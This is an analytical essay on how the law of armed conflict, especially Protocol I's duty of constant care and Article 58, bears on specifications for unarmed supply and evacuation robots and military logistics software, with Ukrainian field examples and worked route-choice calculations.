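# Using the law of armed conflict to specify how unarmed military robots and AI should behave

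## The law of armed conflict and the machines that carry no weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the set of treaties and customary rules that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight, and that protect people who take no part in the fighting or no longer do. Soldiers and military lawyers usually call it the law of armed conflict. It applies equally to both sides once fighting has begun. A different branch of law deals with who started the war and whether they had any right to.

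States wrote down most of the law of armed conflict in 1949 and 1977. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 deal with wounded and sick soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, contains most of the written rules on the conduct of hostilities, which govern whom and what a force may attack and how much care it must take. States are also bound by customary law, which consists of rules they consistently follow and accept as law. The Protocol covers wars between states, while the customary versions of its main rules also cover civil wars.

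IHL binds states, organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and individuals, who can stand trial for serious violations. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 have joined Protocol I, including Ukraine and Russia, which both joined long before their present war. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so its rules bind American forces only where they are also customary law. The US government accepts the core rules as customary law but disputes some of the details. Anyone writing requirements for an American robot therefore has to check which version of a rule applies.

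The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) divides the rules in its online casebook according to whether a party to the conflict holds the person affected. Geneva Law covers people already in a party's hands, such as prisoners, while Hague Law covers people exposed to the fire of a party that does not hold them. In the ICRC's experience, applying one where the other belongs is among the most frequent mistakes that students, practitioners, journalists and courts make. It would be an easy mistake to make with a robot that carries shells forward and brings back a wounded prisoner on the same day.

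### Three principles and two definitions

Article 48 of Protocol I sets out distinction, one of the three principles that govern the conduct of hostilities. The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality. It prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths and injuries and the damage to civilian objects expected as side effects would, singly or together, be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, planners must not launch such an attack.

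Article 57 opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and also sets out specific precautions for attacks. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm to be excessive. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, counting both humanitarian and military considerations.

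These rules depend on the definitions of "attacks" and "military objective". Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A platoon that fires back from its trench is therefore attacking, but a driver who brings it water is not. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances ruling at the time. Almost any object can qualify if an army puts it to military use. The ICRC warns technology companies in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that their own infrastructure can become a military objective in this way.

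An ordinary targeting decision involves all three principles. Suppose a brigade learns that the enemy keeps artillery shells in a warehouse on the edge of a town, with a street market on one side and a row of houses on the other. The staff must first verify that the shells are there, since only that use makes the warehouse a military objective, and they may not aim at the market or the houses. They then estimate that a strike at noon, which would also set off the shells, might kill twenty people, and they must weigh those deaths against how much losing the shells would hamper the guns now firing on the brigade. They also look for ways to do less damage, such as striking at three in the morning when the market is empty, using a smaller bomb, or giving a warning if the enemy could not use it to move the shells. If a drone overhead shows a crowd gathering by the warehouse just before the strike,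 someone must redo the estimate and perhaps call the aircraft back.

The articles set no number of deaths at which the noon strike becomes excessive, so two careful staffs could disagree about the same warehouse.

### A law for people and a specification for machines

An engineer instead needs a specification, which states what a system must, may and must not do, precisely enough to build and test against. One line for a supply vehicle might require it to slow to walking pace when its sensors detect a person within ten metres of the planned path, and to stop if the person comes within three. The distances are invented, but the form is typical. The line includes a condition the sensors can detect, an action the vehicle can perform, and a threshold a team can measure on a test range to decide whether the vehicle passes.

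*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, an ICRC position paper, states that the "rules of international humanitarian law are addressed to humans". People must comply with the rules and answer for breaking them, and combatants cannot hand over the judgements the rules require to a machine or an algorithm. Many of the key terms, such as "excessive" and "feasible", are open-ended standards that require judgement in each case and set no fixed threshold. Even "military objective" has an abstract definition, which is harder to program than a list. The ICRC explains in its casebook that an exhaustive list would have greatly simplified practical application, but nobody could draw one up because an object becomes a military objective through its use, not its intrinsic character.

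Compliance is also easier to check for an unarmed vehicle, because a test engineer can record what it did. The death toll alone cannot show whether an attack was lawful, because that depends on what the attacker could reasonably judge beforehand. An investigator therefore needs to know both sides' military plans, which neither has to publish.

Copying treaty articles into a requirements document achieves very little. Someone has to work out what a commander's duties imply for how the commander's equipment should behave, months before anyone knows exactly where it will be used.

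### Robots in service in Ukraine

Unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are no longer unusual. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) attributes their rise to small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These drones are now so numerous near the Ukrainian front that ordinary vehicles can hardly carry supplies, rotate troops or collect casualties there. The two kinds of UGV relevant here are supply robots, which carry military stores, and evacuation robots, which carry casualties.

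The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) lists 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Farrell reports 31,398 for October, or about a thousand a day. Some of the early growth may reflect changes in reporting. The count comes from DELTA, the battlefield software in which units plan robot missions and report the results, and units earn points for verified missions that they can exchange for equipment. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) shows that units were still joining the scheme in December 2025. But reporting alone probably doesn't account for a fourfold rise in nine months, and purchases have also grown. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) reports that over 22,000 UGVs were contracted in roughly the first half of the year, nearly double the total for all of 2025.

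A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms of ammunition, water or food, but bigger machines are arriving. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger*, reports that the National Guard has received a car-sized robot that can haul 1.5 tons or bring out three wounded soldiers at once.

Ground robots carry supplies far more often than they evacuate the wounded. The first DELTA figures that ArmyInform gives are 4,300 verified supply missions in two weeks of December, against about 60 evacuations. Auto24's June report, *Сколько жизней спасли наземные роботы на службе гвардейцев* (2026), gives the National Guard's totals for 2026 as almost 1,500 tonnes of cargo and a little over a hundred wounded. At 200 to 300 kilograms a trip, that is roughly 50 to 75 loads for each casualty, close to the December ratio.

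An evacuation takes much more organising than a supply run. Members of a Ukrainian brigade told the Kyiv Post that a reconnaissance drone always flies the route ahead of the robot, often with armed drones overhead for cover, and that the evacuation typically takes around three hours. The robot can drive right up to the casualty, while a pickup truck might have to stop dozens of metres short and leave soldiers to carry the stretcher in the open. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, describes a case in which a medical battalion needed seven attempts to bring out a soldier who had spent 33 days behind Russian lines. The vehicle that succeeded carried the soldier in an armoured capsule. It hit a mine, was hit by an explosive dropped from a drone on the way back, and finished the 64-kilometre mission with a damaged wheel.

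The same robot often fills both roles. *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how a brigade took a robot that usually hauls ammunition and sent it to collect civilians whom a Russian drone had wounded in their house. Russia uses ground robots too, and each side hunts the other's. By Ukraine's count, drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots in the year to mid-September (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). Evacuation robots also come under fire (Murdoch, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, 2026).

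### Who is driving

RAND's April 2026 commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* describes most ground robots as remotely operated, over either a radio link that the enemy can jam or a fibre-optic cable that limits range and can snap. Any autonomy they had tended to serve narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen.

Self-driving robots have since been tried at the front. In October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route near Kharkiv. Software drove 93% of the route, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. According to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026), another robot had first driven the route and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed the model while using its cameras to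 detect the road, the verge and any obstacles. The regiment says autonomous evacuation is the next stage.

That 93% comes from one route that the regiment had mapped in advance. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) relays an interview in which Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the software can manage on average 20 to 30% of typical routes. Kopach wants the operator free to watch for drones, mines and ambushes, and eventually to run several robots at once. On active sectors a robot usually lasts three or four missions. Another developer reports a longer run, in which AI drove robots along a 17-hour front-line route. Katola's *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) attributes the claim that this was a world first to the developer alone.

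The American picture is mostly one of experiments:

- In April 2025 an uncrewed vessel in Hawaii delivered a loaded ground robot to shore without a crew, as Jones (2025), in *Redefining logistics*, describes.
- That July, paratroopers in Georgia tried out a self-driving vehicle for bringing up mortar ammunition, the subject of Army Times' *Paratroopers test autonomous vehicle with AI for mortar resupply*.
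- U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* covers tests of kits that let one crewed truck lead up to seven driverless ones.
- A trial of supply robots for the Arctic is still to come, at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, according to Peck (2026), in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*.

A few vehicles have got further. Since September 2024, the Army has used one called the Fenris, which can run by remote control or autonomously (Cronkite News, 2026).

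Software that isn't part of a physical machine belongs in the same group. DELTA already handles mission planning for Ukraine's robots. The best-known American work on triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, is research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a competition in which teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties and measure their vital signs from a distance. It has also run a separate programme on algorithms that would make triage decisions themselves.

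Lawyers have given these systems much less attention than weapons. The ICRC counts logistics among the military uses of AI and is clear that IHL applies to AI in war, but it worries most about autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations. In its position paper, it comments only briefly on vehicles in general, saying that more autonomy may raise questions about safety and how people and machines work together, and that the debate about self-driving cars may hold lessons.

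Unlike a self-driving car, an unarmed military machine may have to carry mortar shells through a village where some residents remain, or may come across a wounded enemy soldier at the side of the road. What must it do in these situations, and can the people who write its specification find the answer in the law of armed conflict?

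## Deciding which rules bind a machine that never attacks

A supply robot carrying mortar shells through a village can run over a civilian, block the only lane to the clinic, or draw an enemy drone onto the house it has stopped beside. Yet most of the best-known rules for protecting civilians in war, those on proportionality and the precautions in Article 57, don't apply to it, because states wrote them for attacks. Moving supplies is not an attack, and neither is sending out a stretcher robot or planning stocks with software. Anyone writing specifications for these systems will probably turn to those rules first, so they need to work out which rules apply before turning them into requirements.

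### Attacks and operations

Paragraph 1 of Article 57, on constant care, covers "military operations", but paragraph 2, which contains most of the specific precautions, opens with "With respect to attacks". Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, treats paragraph 3, on choosing between targets, as limited to attacks too, and reads "military operations" as also including troop movements, manoeuvres, deployments and retreats. The British military manual reads the term the same way, and the International Law Association's study group (2017) cites the manual with approval in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*.

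Medical runs fit the term "military operations" less easily. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol describes such operations as activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat", which suits delivering shells better than evacuating casualties. Another passage, which Diamond and van Benthem (2026) also quote in *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, covers all movements and activities "related to hostilities". Collecting a soldier wounded an hour earlier surely falls within that. An evacuation robot can run over a civilian as easily as a supply robot can, so a cautious specification assumes that constant care covers both.

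### What constant care demands

No treaty defines constant care. The study group describes it as a continuous duty to reduce risk and prevent harm, which a force meets through due diligence. A robot could therefore injure someone even though everyone responsible for it complied with the law. The duty grows with the danger, so a robot passing a school at the end of lessons requires more care than one crossing an empty field.

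The duty is to "spare" civilians, but the article doesn't list the harms from which a force must spare them. The proportionality rule covers only death, injury and damage to objects. The *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, which collects official American statements on each article, reproduces an example from the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual in which an attacker must count the damage a strike would do to a nearby market but can ignore the trade lost while the market is shut.

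Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, reads "spare" much more widely. On this reading a force must consider harmful effects of many kinds whenever it makes decisions about its operations, and must take all feasible measures to avoid or reduce them. Gillard's examples come from health care, and several describe things that a supply column does every day:

- **Access.** Military vehicles near a hospital may frighten off wounded enemy fighters who need treatment. They are also targets, so they put the patients at risk. Forces should keep their distance, leave some safe and direct routes open, and tell the hospital which ones.
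- **Electricity and water.** Nobody may intentionally cut off a hospital's supply. If fighting damages the lines or pipes, the side that controls them should try to repair them as soon as is feasible. While the power is out, it should help the hospital get a substitute, such as fuel for generators.
- **Movement.** Checkpoints can delay patients, staff and medicines. Forces could give them a separate lane, agree on lists of goods that need little searching, and warn the next checkpoint that an ambulance is coming so that soldiers don't search it twice.

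Of these, Gillard words only the ban on cutting supplies as a "must". The others are worded as things forces should or could do, depending on the context. Diamond and van Benthem extend the duty to mental harm that builds up over many operations. Robots that pass the same house at three every morning might do no harm on any one night but still leave the family ill after a whole winter. Diamond and van Benthem present this as their own interpretation, and it would be hard for a staff that plans one run at a time to apply.

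Feasibility limits all this. Article 57(1) doesn't contain the word, but Diamond and van Benthem accept that the duty extends only to what is reasonably possible in the circumstances. Lawyers disagree over whether cost is relevant. The US manual lists it among the relevant circumstances. The study group objects that commanders could too easily use expense as an excuse, though it agrees that they may save equipment that is scarce and hard to replace. It also finds no duty to buy the most modern technology, but once an army has issued a piece of equipment, its forces must use it if it is available, makes military sense and will reduce harm to civilians. The group was discussing attacks, but its reasoning also applies well to unarmed robots. An army needn't fit every supply vehicle with a thermal camera, but an operator who switches one off in a village to save the battery should have a good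 reason.

Constant care also applies at the design stage. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites it alongside the duty to take precautions in attack, and argues that armed forces developing software to support military decisions should consider how to design it specifically to protect civilians, for example by alerting troops when civilians are present.

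### A separate duty or a general principle

Some lawyers doubt that Article 57(1) is binding by itself. They can cite the article's title, "Precautions in attack", and the ICRC's commentary, which describes the later paragraphs as the practical application of the principle in the first. On that view, a force that follows the attack rules has taken constant care, and a supply robot has almost nothing to comply with. The US manual tends to support this reading, since it says the duty of constant care should be read consistently with Article 57 as a whole.

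The case for a separate duty is stronger. The paragraph uses "shall", the ordinary word for an obligation. Lawyers also read treaties on the assumption that each provision has some effect, and this one would have hardly any if it only repeated the attack rules below it. Quéguiner adds that a paragraph with a wider scope than those around it can create obligations that they do not. The study group agreed that the duty covers the entire range of military operations. Diamond and van Benthem reach the same conclusion, but worry that the duty leaves the parties so much discretion that it could lose much of its practical effect.

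For an American system, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The *Unofficial United States Guide* quotes Matheson, a State Department lawyer, supporting "all practicable precautions" in the conduct of military operations to minimise incidental death, injury and damage. That wording covers operations of every kind and lists the same harms as the proportionality rule. Both views therefore give good support to a requirement to brake for pedestrians, but a requirement to keep the clinic road open depends on Gillard's wider reading of "spare", and an American lawyer might call it good practice rather than a legal duty. The Department of Defense has revised its manual since the edition the guide quotes (*Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*), so the current text needs checking.

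### Other rules that need no attack

Article 58 deals with the danger that a force brings to the civilians around it. As far as feasible, each side must move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. A robot carrying shells is a military objective wherever it stops, and so is the shed where a battalion charges twenty of them. The US manual accepts that armies often have legitimate reasons to be in towns, but the Protocol bans deliberately using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military operations, and Quéguiner calls this ban absolute.

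Specific protection also applies whether or not anyone is attacking. A force must respect and protect the wounded and sick at all times, and Gillard notes that the law sets no minimum severity for the wound or illness. Anyone who needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts qualifies. The same protection covers medical staff, facilities and transports that meet certain conditions, so it can affect how a robot must treat those it meets and whether the robot itself is protected.

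A party to a conflict has further duties toward people in its power. Article 75 of the Protocol guarantees humane treatment, without adverse distinction, to those who have no better protection under another rule. The United States, which rejects other parts of the Protocol, applies Article 75 to anyone it detains in a war between states. A captured soldier strapped to a robot is in the power of the side that operates it. A similar rule protects property. According to the ICRC, a party may destroy houses in territory it occupies or controls only if the necessities of the conflict imperatively demand it, whether or not the houses are military objectives. A driver who flattens a garden wall there to save two minutes would probably fail that test.

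### Borrowing proportionality by analogy

Suppose a battery needs forty robot-loads of shells by morning, and the road to it runs past the village clinic. The traffic will keep ambulances off the road for six hours. The military staff have found no other road and have spread out the departures as far as they can, but they still think a patient may die. The duty of constant care required them to reduce the harm, but the article does not set a point at which they must give up the delivery.

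Proportionality does set such a limit for attacks, which makes it tempting to borrow. The argument would run like this:

1. Proportionality exists because civilian lives count against military gains.
2. A patient who dies because robots blocked the road is as dead as one hit by a shell fragment, so the reason for the rule covers both.
3. No other rule puts a ceiling on harm of this kind.
4. Where the reason for a rule covers a case that its wording misses, and no other rule fills the gap, people should apply the rule to that case as well.

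Proportionality gives weight to civilian lives but permits some civilian deaths. An attacker who expects to kill two civilians while destroying an ammunition dump may be acting lawfully. An engineer who copied the rule into a supply robot's requirements could end up allowing the robot a certain number of casualties per tonne of shells, which the duty of constant care does not permit.

The comparison between the two deaths fits some harms better than others. An attacker often can't destroy the dump without killing the people next door, but a robot vehicle can usually stop, so it makes little sense to weigh a pedestrian's life against its cargo. The blocked road is a closer match because the staff are trading one thing against another.

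Whether there is a gap depends on whether constant care is a separate duty or only a principle. If it is a separate duty, it already involves some weighing, since "feasible" takes account of both humanitarian and military considerations. But the study group quotes the chair of an ICRC expert meeting, who called proportionality absolute and precautions relative. A relative duty to reduce harm may still allow the convoy to go. If constant care is only a principle, the gap is much wider, but a lawyer who denies that Article 57(1) binds anyone is unlikely to accept an unwritten duty.

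The weakest step is inferring a new rule from the reason for an existing one. States used "operations" in one paragraph of Article 57 and "attacks" in the next, which looks deliberate. Applying the attack rule to operations anyway would invent law that states never agreed to. A criminal court could not do so, because Article 75 forbids convicting people for acts that were not offences when they committed them. The US manual leaves somewhat more room by letting the general principles of the law guide conduct where no specific rule applies, but such guidance falls far short of a prohibition.

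So the analogy does not describe what the law requires. An armed force can still adopt a ceiling as its own policy, and probably should, provided that it uses the ceiling only to stop deliveries and never to excuse them. For example, the staff with the forty loads might have to refer the decision to a named commander whenever the expected harm to civilians looks out of proportion to what the delivery would achieve.

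### Domestic law and human rights law

Other laws still apply alongside IHL. A robot taking shells from a factory to a depot 500 kilometres behind the front may have to follow national rules on road traffic, explosives and vehicle safety, unless the country exempts its forces. These rules are often more useful to an engineer than a treaty because many set numerical limits, such as a speed limit, a maximum axle weight or a minimum distance between parked explosives and the nearest house.

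Human rights law matters most where a state controls the people concerned. The ICRC notes that human rights rules on law enforcement govern the use of force against people in a party's power. Diamond and van Benthem add the right to health, which covers clean water, sanitation and food as well as medical care. It obliges states to take active steps. War may limit what a state can do for people under its jurisdiction, but they keep the right. Ukraine and Russia have both joined the covenant that contains it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Where human rights law and IHL conflict, American doctrine prefers the more specific rule. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of a US Army and Marine Corps field manual, treats IHL as the controlling law for hostilities and the protection of war victims. The chapter also warns that partner states often have treaty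 obligations that the United States lacks, which matters when designing a robot for export.

### Eight questions, in order

A specification writer can sort these rules by asking the following questions about each system and the job it will do:

1. Is there an armed conflict, and is the job part of it? If not, only domestic law and human rights law apply. If so, they apply alongside IHL.
2. Which treaties bind the force that will use the system and the partners it will work with, and how do their governments read them?
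3. Will anyone use information or advice from the system to plan, decide on or carry out an attack? If so, those people must follow all of Article 57, and the functions that help them need requirements of their own.
4. Will the system carry, meet or affect anyone or anything with specific protection, or claim that protection for itself?
5. Will it hold people in its own side's power, or destroy property in territory that its side controls?
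6. How else could it harm civilians, counting lost access and services as well as injuries? Constant care requires feasible steps to prevent this.
7. Could its load or position bring enemy fire onto civilians? If so, Article 58 applies, along with the ban on shielding.
8. What serious harm could remain after all those steps? Here the force needs a policy on when to stop.

Several sets of rules can apply to one machine at once, so the writer should work through all the questions even after answering yes to one. The writer should also record whether each requirement comes from settled law, a disputed reading of the law or the force's own policy. The ICRC warned in 2024 that some states treat precautions more as a policy option than as a legal obligation. This is easier to do when requirements have no recorded source, because a programme manager who is short of money can cut any of them as optional.

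### Three systems

The first example is a Ukrainian robot that brings shells and drinking water to a mortar platoon, with a camera that only its driver uses. Protocol I binds Ukraine, so the specification can draw on all of Article 57. The driver has no say in what the platoon fires the shells at, so the attack rules bind the people who choose the targets. Carrying water doesn't give the robot specific protection. If the robot comes across a wounded soldier from either side, the driver must respect and protect that soldier. Most of the specification will come from the duty of constant care and Article 58. It will cover how slowly the robot passes people, which lanes it keeps clear, and where it parks and charges.

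If the battalion passes the same robot's camera feed to an artillery battery, the driving is still an operation without an attack, and its requirements don't change. The feed is different because officers will use it to find and check targets. Quéguiner describes a chain of decisions with responsibility at every step. Intelligence services are responsible if their information is unreliable or leads to mistakes, and planners are responsible if they have reliable information but decide badly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. If they doubt that a target is military, they must find out more before they fire.

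The feed also changes what is feasible. The study group observes that only a commander with live images can keep checking a target up to and during the attack. A battery that sees children walk into the picture must reconsider the strike, and can no longer claim it didn't know they were there. The feed therefore needs an accurate time and position on every image, a visible warning when the picture is old, and a quick way for the driver to tell the battery that something has changed. Cropping each frame to the suspected gun would save bandwidth, but it would also cut the children out of the picture. If AI picks out the targets, the ICRC would also expect a legal review of the system.

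The last system is an army's logistics software, which must divide 10,000 litres of diesel between a brigade that wants 9,000 and a civilian hospital whose generator burns 1,000 a day. The mains power is out, and the next tanker is due in three days. Withholding fuel from one's own hospital isn't an attack, even if the brigade uses the fuel to drive to an attack, so proportionality doesn't apply. If the hospital qualifies for specific protection, the army must respect and protect it. The army must treat any wounded prisoners inside humanely, and the right to health applies to everyone there.

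The soldiers' obligations also depend on who owns the diesel. If some of it already belongs to the hospital, soldiers who simply take it may be looting, which Gillard notes is forbidden without exception. If it all belongs to the army, Gillard's reading of constant care supports helping the hospital to get generator fuel, but doesn't set how much. A sensible specification would reserve 3,000 litres for the hospital for the three days and let the software divide the other 7,000. It would also forbid the software to use the reserve without a commander's approval, and require it to display how many hours of power the hospital would lose as a result.

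The decision is hard when the brigade says it will be overrun if it has less than 9,000 litres. Before approving the change, the commander has to ask what else is feasible: an earlier tanker, fuel from another unit, moving the ventilator patients, or running the generator only for the operating theatre. If none of these works, the commander still has no figure from IHL for how many litres the hospital must keep.

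## Supply robots: routes, loads and danger to civilians

The enemy may lawfully blow up a robot that carries shells, and the explosion can kill people nearby. A supply robot can therefore endanger civilians just by being near them. Engineers know how to keep a vehicle from hitting pedestrians, but few have had to write a requirement for where it should be if someone attacks it.

### Why the enemy may strike it

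A robot loaded with shells is a military objective. An empty one returning to base generally is too, because the definition covers an object's nature and purpose as well as its present use, and the robot is military equipment that will carry more shells. A load of water doesn't protect it either, because Article 54 of Protocol I protects the food and drinking water that civilians need to survive, but not supplies that sustain only soldiers.

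The enemy must stop shooting at an army lorry driver who surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight, but no rule requires them to spare a supply robot that gets stuck.

Drone pilots also have reason to suspect that a robot is more than a carrier. Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, reports that the British Army recently used two tracked robots as forward scouts on an exercise in Kenya and linked them to its digital targeting network. South (2024), in *Marines test robotic mule that could carry weapons, sensors*, describes an American machine meant to carry loads for troops on foot. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* lists combat among the robots' tasks, alongside supply and evacuation. The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such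 as houses and schools. Jensen (2017), in *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, notes that the US government denies that even this presumption is customary law.

The attacker still has to weigh the likely harm to nearby civilians against the military gain. Destroying one robot and 250 kilograms of stores is a modest gain, so a strike beside a bread queue could easily be excessive. But the pilot might not see the queue or might not care, and strikes on robots are common enough to plan for. The robot's owner is also forbidden to deliberately use the queue as cover.

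### Parking and charging

Article 58(b), on keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas, uses the word "locating", which clearly applies to a robot that charges in a shed for ten hours. It applies less clearly to a robot that drives past in forty seconds, but Article 58(c), the duty to take other necessary precautions, covers the drive. Jensen calls these duties "far from trivial", even though they require only what is feasible.

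They probably bind the United States too, at least in wars between states. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that Article 58 was customary law and that no state appeared to contest it. They are less certain to apply in civil wars. States rejected a similar provision when they negotiated Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on such wars, and experts have since disagreed about whether customary law contains such a rule.

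Armies have long housed soldiers in towns. Jensen quotes the American lawyer W. Hays Parks, who listed hygiene, morale and communications among the reasons and saw nothing necessarily sinister in the practice. Hygiene and morale don't apply to robots. A robot needs electricity, cover from drones and a mechanic, so an army has a weaker justification for keeping twenty robots behind a block of flats than for keeping twenty soldiers there. But if the robots are moved out of town, someone must dig shelters, run generators and guard the site, and the robots must start each run with a longer drive on the same battery.

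The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Jensen also quotes, argues that the words "densely populated" do not permit armies to mix military equipment with civilians where few people live. A parking requirement should therefore use the distance to the nearest inhabited building, not population density, so that it also covers a hamlet of five houses. The article gives no distance. To take invented figures, an army might decide that a robot may not stop for more than ten minutes within 100 metres of an inhabited building if empty, or within 400 metres if loaded, unless it has broken down or a named officer has approved the stop.

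A few kinds of place have rules of their own, which a planner can draw on the robot's map:

- **Hospitals.** Article 12(4) requires the parties, whenever possible, to site medical units where attacks on military objectives won't endanger them. Gillard reads this in reverse too, which adds to the reasons under constant care for keeping robots at a distance. A robot charging in the yard could even turn that part of the hospital into a military objective.
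- **Churches and monuments.** Article 53 forbids using those that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples to support the military effort. A famous monastery can't be a depot, however thick its walls.
- **Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.** Under Article 56, the parties must try to avoid locating military objectives near them. The Article doesn't flatly forbid driving across a dam, which may be the only crossing for 30 kilometres, but nobody should leave a load of shells on one.
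- **Places without defences.** Under Article 59, a party can declare a town near the front open to occupation, provided that it removes its mobile military equipment and stops all activity there in support of operations. One shell delivery could cost the town that status. Demilitarised zones, which both sides create by agreement, need the same treatment on the map.

### Choosing a route

A planner can send a supply robot to a mortar platoon by two routes. Route A runs through a village, where buildings hide the robot from drones for much of the way. Route B goes around the village over open fields. All the figures here are invented.

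| Route | Chance of a strike per run | Civilians within reach of the explosion | Expected exposures per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the village | 4% | 6 | 0.24 |
| B, over the fields | 9% | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. An exposure is one civilian within reach of the explosion, whether or not that person is hurt.

Route B is safer for civilians but riskier for robots. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many robots, *v*, one exposed civilian counts for. Measured in robots, the harm from a run is then 0.04 + 0.24*v* on A and 0.09 + 0.045*v* on B. The two are equal when *v* is 0.05 divided by 0.195, or about 0.26. Leaving delay aside, B is better whenever one exposed civilian counts for more than about a quarter of a robot.

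Over a thousand runs, the army would lose fifty more robots with B than with A, but A would put 195 more civilians within reach of an explosion. If one in ten of those civilians died, choosing A would save fifty robots but lead to about twenty more deaths, a trade few commanders would defend in public.

Small changes in the assumptions can move the threshold a lot. If the detour's delay is as bad for the platoon as losing a tenth of a robot, B is better only when *v* is above 0.77. If delay again doesn't matter but the chance of a strike in the village is actually 2%, the threshold is 0.93. Nobody at the front knows these chances to within a couple of percentage points, so planning software should show a range rather than a single best route.

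Losing a robot costs money and may also endanger soldiers. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that such losses force Russia to put troops and armour back into supply runs. Suppose that one soldier dies on a replacement run for every fifty robots lost. Choosing Route B would then lead to one soldier's death over the thousand runs, compared with about twenty civilian deaths on Route A. If one soldier died for every two robots lost, Route B would lead to twenty-five soldiers' deaths, and the commander's choice would be much harder.

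Timing can remove the trade-off between robots and civilians. If an average of only 0.5 civilians are within reach on Route A at three in the morning, the expected exposures fall to 0.02, and Route A is better than Route B for both. But people asleep beside the road are still within reach, so the planner has to count residents as well as the people visible on a drone's camera. The result will be very different for a half-empty village and a full one. Always moving at three also makes the robots easy to ambush.

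Choosing a route or a time requires finding the practical options and comparing the danger each poses to civilians. This requirement comes from the duty of constant care and Article 58(c). Meeting it takes time and battery charge, and sometimes means losing robots. The comparison should include danger to civilian objects as well as people. Gillard writes that forces should take all feasible precautions when operations other than attacks damage the power or water supply of a civilian medical facility. A robot carrying a 1.5-ton load could damage such a supply by driving over a shallow water main.

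Software that estimates the chance of a strike from past losses may rate roads beside hospitals as safer, because the enemy holds fire there and more robots return. A program that minimises losses would then send more and more robots past the hospital, although nobody intended to use the patients as a shield. Gillard explains that the ban on shielding covers only deliberate placement, but that systematic conduct may indicate intent. Staff who noticed the pattern and let it continue would risk being found to have intended the shielding. The program should therefore assign a road beside a hospital the same strike rate as a similar road with no hospital.

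### Who sets the exchange rate

The law of armed conflict does not set a value for *v*, because the word "feasible" leaves the weighing to people. If no one in authority chooses the value, a programmer will choose it by typing a default into a settings file, perhaps in another country and two years before the war.

The commander responsible for operations in the area should set the value in writing, with a legal adviser, before the robots leave. That commander knows how badly the platoon needs the shells and is accountable for what happens to the village. An operator with a drone overhead doesn't have time to settle it. A defence ministry could also set a minimum for all commanders, so that neighbouring brigades don't put very different values on the same villagers.

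Some planners will want to avoid assigning a number to civilian exposure. They could instead tell the software to consider only routes where the chance of losing the robot is below 10%, and to pick the one with the fewest expected exposures. Here that gives Route B, but a limit of 8% would send every robot through the village. The limit also trades civilian exposure against robot losses, in a way that is harder to see. An explicit value is uncomfortable to write down, but a commander can read it and object.

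The value only ranks routes. The best route may still be unacceptable, and if every road is bad, the planner still has to decide whether to make the delivery at all.

### What to put on one robot

Civilian goods should travel on a separate run with no military stores aboard, even when the robot already passes the people who need them. The village on Route A needs drinking water, but a robot carrying water alongside shells would still be a lawful target. A strike would destroy the villagers' water, and people coming to collect it would gather around ammunition. Transporting casualties raises a further problem, because a medical vehicle can lose its protection if it carries shells.

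This rule is again based on Article 58(c), together with the duty of constant care, and it requires an extra trip. If the chance of losing a robot is 4% per trip, sending two robots instead of one raises the chance of losing at least one from 4% to almost 8%. On days when the force can spare only one robot, one delivery will have to wait.

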